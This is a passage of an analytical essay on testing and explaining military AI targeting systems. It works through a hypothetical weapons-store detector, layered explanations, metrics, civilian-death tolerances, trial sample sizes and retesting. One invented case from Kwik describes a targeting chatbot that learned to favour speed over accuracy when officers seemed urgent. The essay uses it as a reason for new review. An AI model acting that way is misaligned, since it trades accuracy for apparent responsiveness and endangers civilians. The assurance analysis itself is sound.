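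Tomsett and colleagues point out that the decision-subject may also be an enemy who wants to know how to avoid detection. An enemy who learned that the detector relies mainly on trucks at night could move weapons in vans by day. Learning that engineers had tested the detector only in clear weather would be just as useful. A force could publish its metrics and whether the system passed, while restricting the test cases, the model's weights and its known blind spots to people with clearance. However, a family whose house the force hit by mistake would learn very little from what it published.

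### One record with several layers

Separate reports for the commander, the staff and the investigators might contradict one another. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) suggests a single composite explanation instead, from which each person takes the part they need. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2019) bases this explanation on the six roles and divides it into three layers.

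| Layer | What it holds | For the weapons store |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Links to the model's internal states | The parts of the network and of the image behind the 0.87 |
| Justification | The relation between input and output, in terms a person can follow | "Mainly heavy trucks at night. Without them, 0.38" |
| Assurance | The policies and rules that bear on whether to trust the system | "Tested in clear weather only; dust reported now" |

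In their example, software monitoring a market's security cameras detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. The system then fetches recent sound recordings, which contain rhythmic chanting, and the combined evidence points to a harmless local dance. Recognising the dance may still take a person who knows the region. The bottom layer would mark the movements and sounds that mattered, the middle layer would explain what they meant, and the top layer would show that the system had evaluated both a harmless and a violent interpretation.

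For the weapons store, the commander would start with the assurance layer and one line of justification. The staff would start with the justification and follow its links down to the footage. Because the layers are connected, a tester could also look for contradictions between them, such as the commander's line mentioning trucks while the bottom layer puts most of the weight on the gate.

In these three layers, "traceability" means a link to the inside of the model, but investigators would also need to know who saw what, and when. A framework should therefore add a fourth part that records how people used the explanation, including the exact screens they saw, the times and their decisions. This part is inferred from what investigators need and isn't in the published scheme.

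Linking the layers makes them consistent, but they could all still be false. If the heat map at the bottom is wrong, the sentence the commander reads will be based on that error. In the 2018 paper, Preece and colleagues warn that even an explanation that highlights plausible features can feed confirmation bias unless it comes with counterfactual cases, such as what the score would be without the trucks. Neither paper reports an experiment on whether people make better decisions with the layers than without them.

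### Matching the requirement to the system

A buyer also has to find out whether the system can supply the explanation each person needs. Sheh and Monteath describe the need and the system's abilities in the same terms, so the buyer can compare them.

Source is where the explanation comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation comes from an outside observer of that process.

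Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers how the system used its inputs. It may only identify which inputs mattered, as a heat map does, or also show how they mattered, as a decision tree does. A model explanation goes further back, to how training produced that behaviour. In their example, if a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a model explanation may suggest where else it will make the same mistake.

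The scope of an explanation is its purpose. A justification explains a particular decision, while a teaching explanation helps someone understand the system more broadly, for instance by showing other cases the system treats as similar.

Sheh and Monteath apply the scheme to forensic work, which in their view needs introspective explanations at model depth. They think a post-hoc account may be enough to help someone use a service robot, and that a designer might even prefer an explanation the user will accept over a true one. That would be a terrible rule for a commander, who has to live with the decision after accepting the explanation. Applied to the weapons store, the scheme might give these requirements:

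| | Source | Depth | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Introspective, or post-hoc with a tested method | How the main fact changes the score | Justification |
| Staff | The same | How each fact changes the score | Justification, plus similar cases such as mills |
| Investigator | Introspective | Model | Both |

A deep neural network can't fully meet the investigator's requirement. Some methods use a network's internal workings, but Sheh and Monteath consider the results only partly introspective, because they aren't guaranteed to reflect the exact operation that produced the output. A buyer who filled in the table before signing a contract would discover this while the force could still choose an interpretable model, or buy the network and make up for some of the gap by preserving every version for replay.

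Choosing a simple kind of model doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Suppose the right rule is that one measurement must exceed another. A decision tree that compares each measurement with fixed numbers can only approximate this rule with many smaller rules, which together may be as hard to read as a neural network's weights.

Sheh and Monteath's scheme dates from 2018, although a copy of the paper went online in 2026. The scheme doesn't cover chatbots that write out their own reasons, which would probably count as post-hoc rationalisation unless someone could show otherwise. Sheh and Monteath leave metrics to future work.

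### Choosing the metrics

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, but a defence ministry could still draw on research on it. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) concludes that, under the Act as first proposed, explanations should enable people to use a system correctly and help others check that it complies with the rules. In the weapons-store case, the first purpose serves the commander and staff, and the second serves testers and investigators.

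They argue that any metric for such explanations should meet at least four criteria:

- It is risk-focused, so it helps people assess the danger to those the system affects.
- It is model-agnostic, so it works for every kind of AI the rules cover.
- It is goal-aware, so it adapts to the different needs of the people who receive explanations.
- It is intelligible and accessible, so others can understand the metric and reproduce its results.

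No family of metrics in the survey clearly meets all four. Metrics that require human subjects can be risk-focused, model-agnostic and goal-aware, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce. Metrics based on causes, or only on "why" questions, do poorly on goal-awareness. Metrics that score a text by the questions it answers come closest. Two of the researchers who wrote the survey also invented one of these metrics, the Degree of Explainability, so another team should repeat the comparison.

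The four criteria also omit truthfulness, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as a separate quality because a good explanation can be wrong. That may be a sensible definition, but a targeting framework that adopted only these criteria could approve a metric that gives false heat maps high scores. The framework would need a fifth criterion, fidelity, with its own test.

For the weapons store, the best single metric is probably the share of false targets that officers accept in a practice set. It measures the danger directly and works with any model and any user who has to accept or reject something. Its weakness is cost, as the survey predicts.

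### Domain, time and the cost of a mistake

How demanding a requirement should be depends on where and how a force uses the system. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025), a note published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, compares underwater vehicles with satellites. An underwater vehicle works with noisy, uncertain signals and may have to identify a mine in real time, when a mistake could kill people. Its operators therefore need confidence levels, real-time explanations and fail-safes. Satellites move in fairly predictable orbits, and their operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can use long audits before and after a manoeuvre. They care more about tracing the calculation.

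The note sorts military activity by five domains, five types of operation and three phases of conflict, from peace to high-intensity war. That makes $5 \times 5 \times 3 = 75$ contexts. With three kinds of user in each, there are 225 possible profiles, but a force would need to write only those for systems it owns.

Even 75 contexts are too coarse for the weapons store example. A strike on an isolated depot and a strike in a town both fall under land, offensive kinetic operations and high-intensity war. But with the same detector and the same tolerance for deaths, the highest tolerable over-reliance in the earlier calculation was 50% for isolated sites and 2.5% for a town. The time available also varies within a context, since the staff have forty minutes and the commander has four. A framework should probably use the note's categories to decide which profiles to write, and record in each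 profile the surroundings and the time available.

Meerveld and Lindelauf also worry that without clear guidance NATO members will apply the alliance's principles inconsistently. Allies are unlikely to agree on how many mistaken deaths they will tolerate, but they could agree on a test and each set their own pass mark. If one ally requires staff to accept fewer than 10% of false targets and another requires fewer than 5%, the same test results can show whether the system and its users meet each requirement.

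### A profile for the weapons store

This profile uses the earlier case of a town and a better detector. Of every 100 labels, 5 are wrong, each mistaken strike kills two civilians, and one such death is tolerated per 100 nominations. The staff may accept at most 10% of the wrong labels, assuming the commander catches none of the mistakes they miss.

| | Commander | Staff | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
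| Decision | Strike, refuse or wait | Reject, ask for more or submit | Establish what happened and who was responsible |
| Time | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | Months |
| Questions to answer | How sure is it? Has anyone tested it in today's conditions? What would change the answer? What else could I do? | What is the evidence, and how old is it? What contradicts it? What else could the building be? | What did the system produce? What did each person see and do? |
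| Main metric | Strikes ordered despite a planted reason to wait | False targets submitted | Past cases that an outsider can't reconstruct |
| Minimum | Below 5% | Below 10% | Below 5% |
| Guard against excess caution | Refuses at most 15% of sound cases | Rejects at most 15% of real stores | Not needed |

The guard against excess caution matters because staff who rejected every nomination would otherwise get a perfect score.

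The commander's limit is stricter than the staff's because nobody checks the commander's decision before launch. The limit is a judgment, and another force could defend a different number. The planted reasons should include some that appear on the screen, such as dust, and some that reach the commander by radio, such as a report that the trucks belong to the mill.

In the investigator's test, someone who wasn't involved would pick past nominations at random and try to reconstruct each one from the records. Part of the sample has to come from sources other than the log, such as flight records and strike orders, because a sample drawn only from the log would leave out any nomination that was never logged.

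Before any of these trials, testers would have to confirm that the system's scores are calibrated, checking clear weather and dust separately, and that its explanation method passes a fidelity test and a randomisation check. Otherwise the trials might measure how well officers cope with a false heat map.

### Separate minimums

It would be tempting to combine the results into one number, since a single score is easy to compare and to put in a contract. Suppose that a force scores the detector from 0 to 1 on nine measures and requires an average of 0.80. The detector gets 0.95 on eight of them, but it keeps no log, so it gets 0 for records. The average is

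$$\frac{8 \times 0.95 + 0}{9} = 0.84$$

The detector passes, and the investigators who arrive two years later find nothing. Giving the log twice the weight would bring the average down to 0.76, but a manufacturer could recover the lost points by improving the screens. A safer rule is to set a minimum $t_i$ for each measure and look at the worst margin:

$$\min_i\,(s_i - t_i) \ge 0$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on measure $i$. If the minimum for records is 0.95, the margin is −0.95 and the detector fails, however good its other scores are.

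Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose the same principle for military AI in general. They assess a system on alignment with the commander's intent, confidence justified by testing, governance, data and the readiness of its users, and require it to meet a minimum on each. They don't give numbers for these minimums or report any trial of the framework.

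They do allow exceptions. In an emergency, a force might deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, as long as its leaders know about the shortfall and take other precautions. Leaders could also deliberately waive the requirement for explanations to deploy an opaque but effective system. A sensible addition would be a written record of every waiver, with a name, a reason and an end date.

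The log should be the last requirement that anyone waives, because nobody can go back and record what was on the commander's screen. A unit that skips the trial with officers can still run one later.

### How many trials are enough?

The published proposals discussed here don't give a sample size, but ordinary statistics can. Suppose that the staff's true failure rate is $p$, where a failure means submitting a false target. The chance that they get through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For the test to support a rate below $p$ with 95% confidence, staff who really failed at rate $p$ should have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

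$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 10%, the formula gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 false targets. For 5%, it gives 58.4, so the test needs 59. With 28 false targets and no failures, the staff would just miss the standard, because $0.9^{28} = 0.052$, which is above 0.05.

A test that allows no failures is hard on good staff. A team that truly submits only 2% of false targets has a 56% chance of catching all 29, so it would fail the test almost half the time. Allowing a few failures in a longer test is fairer:

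| Failures allowed | Trials to support a rate below 10% | Trials to support a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

With 61 trials and two failures allowed, the same team would pass 88% of the time. The force has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures before the test begins. A team that really fails 10% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 29-trial test on one attempt, but a 38% chance if it can take the test up to ten times.

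The trials also have to be independent. Twenty-nine images of the same mill are closer to one trial than to 29. The same problem arises when each officer does many trials, because one officer's mistakes tend to resemble each other. A common correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per officer and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same officer. If six officers do ten trials each and the correlation is 0.2, the 60 trials give only as much information as about 21 independent ones, too few for either standard. Sixty officers doing one trial each would give the full 60. Each set of conditions also needs its own sample, since 59 good results in clear weather don't support a claim about dust.

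Passing is weaker evidence than it may sound. If a force reviews 342 nominations a day, the pace at which the United States struck targets in Iran, and 5% of the labels are wrong, about 17 false targets arrive each day. Staff who meet the 10% standard could still submit 1.7 of them, which at two deaths each would kill more than three civilians a day. A tolerance of one death per 100 nominations allows this. A certificate that read "explainable" would not show it, so the certificate should instead name the users, the conditions, the failure rate that the test supports and the number of mistaken strikes that rate could produce.

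### Who writes the test, and what does it cost?

Browne and Bailey want an independent team to assess each system, perhaps from the Pentagon's test community or its AI office, because developers tend to be optimistic about their own work. For the weapons store, the assessor should also be independent of the headquarters, because its commander may want the system in service soon.

An independent assessor can make it harder for staff and manufacturers to train to the test. If every false target in the practice set is a grain mill, the staff will learn to reject mills but may still submit a clinic as a target. A manufacturer can likewise tune its heat maps to do well when testers cover parts of the image with black squares. The assessor should therefore write new cases for each round, keep them secret until the test, and mix in some old ones for comparison. If the staff miss 1 of 30 old false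 targets and 7 of 30 new ones, they have probably learned the test. Practice is still worthwhile because it can teach staff useful habits, such as asking whose trucks they are looking at.

If 5 in every 100 labels are wrong, a realistic test needs 580 nominations to include 29 false targets, which takes 387 hours to review at forty minutes each. The assessor could raise the share of false targets to 20%, which cuts the test to 145 nominations and 97 hours, or about 19 hours for each of five teams. But research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that people over-rely more on automation that is nearly always right. Staff who meet a false target in every five nominations may be more alert than they would be at work, so the shorter test could overstate how well they perform there.

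The commander's test would take less time. Running 59 cases with a planted reason to wait and 59 sound ones, at four minutes each, would take about eight hours, which a force could spread over many commanders.

Browne and Bailey accept that testing takes time and money, and would apply their framework lightly to a logistics program and in full to an autonomous weapon. In wartime, they would speed up the process but keep the essential checks. They also admit formal governance can turn into box-checking. A count of false targets is somewhat harder to fake than a form confirming that a review took place, but only if the assessor has the power to fail a system that the force badly wants.

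### Retesting after an update

Engineers may update a model every few weeks, and nobody can repeat 97 hours of trials each time. Browne and Bailey suggest rerunning automated tests whenever the model changes. Evaluators could then repeat the trials with officers only when those tests show an important difference.

The automated tests have to compare reasons as well as scores. The retrained detector in the earlier example still gave the weapons store a score of 0.87, but the main reason had changed from the trucks to the guarded gate. A test that checked only scores on similar buildings could miss this, and staff who had learned to ask about trucks would be asking the wrong question. One possible rule, with suggested numbers, is to run the old and new versions on 300 past cases and repeat the trials with officers if, in more than 5% of cases, the score crosses an alert level or the main reason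 changes.

A system can also need a new test when nobody has changed the software. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) quotes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires a new review for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Moving the weapons-store detector from a dry region to a snowy one would be a good reason to test it again.

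Kwik thinks even that list leaves out an important case. He imagines drones that pass careful testing and then kill several civilians over a month, because a pattern on the local clothing causes the software to make errors when seen from one particular angle. In a second invented case, a chatbot that helps officers analyse targets has learned to detect urgency in their questions and to favour speed over accuracy. In both cases, people learn something new about the system, but most rules on repeat reviews wouldn't apply because neither the software nor its surroundings have changed. Kwik wants new knowledge to count as a reason for review, and legal approval to remain provisional for as long as a force uses the system.

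### Reports from deployment

That kind of knowledge comes mostly from units in the field. Kwik wants them to report mistakes up the chain of command and to one another, because a platoon that sees one misidentified civilian will probably treat it as an accident, while five platoons that share reports may recognise a pattern. Systems could help by logging every input and output. Meerveld and Lindelauf propose a database of military AI incidents, with different levels for a minor sensor error and a lethal malfunction.

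Commanders shouldn't wait for a full diagnosis before taking precautions. In the drone case, Kwik would accept a commander who grounded the drones, used them only after reconnaissance had found no local civilians nearby, or kept them for defence where no civilians were present. He would not accept a commander who guessed, correctly but without evidence, that patterned clothing was to blame and kept flying whenever nobody wearing it was in sight. If units report that two buildings the detector identified as weapons stores were actually mills, the staff should take extra care with every building that has trucks at night until someone finds the cause.

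Field reports should also change the thresholds. The staff's limit depends partly on the share of labels that are wrong and the number of people a mistaken strike kills, and field reports can correct both figures. Suppose they show that 10 labels in every 100 are wrong in this town, instead of 5. The limit would fall from 10% to 5%, and the staff's perfect result on 29 false targets would no longer be enough. They would need a perfect result on at least 59, even though their own work hadn't got worse. If a mistaken strike also turned out to kill four people instead of two, the limit would fall to 2.5%, and they would need a perfect result on at least 119. The number of deaths the government will tolerate should change only if the government openly decides to change it.

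Relaxing a limit just because few reports of mistakes come in would be risky. Kwik notes that assessments after a strike rarely account for harm to civilians and mostly cover whether the attack achieved its military aim. A month without reported mistakes might mean that the detector has improved or that nobody checked. A force could therefore tighten a limit as soon as credible reports of mistakes arrive, but relax it only after a new test or an independent check of what was in the buildings.

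All of this takes people, communications and surveillance aircraft that commanders will want for other things. Kwik presents his approach as best practice rather than binding law, and accepts that states with few resources may struggle with it. He suggests these states could require manufacturers to build monitoring into the systems they sell.
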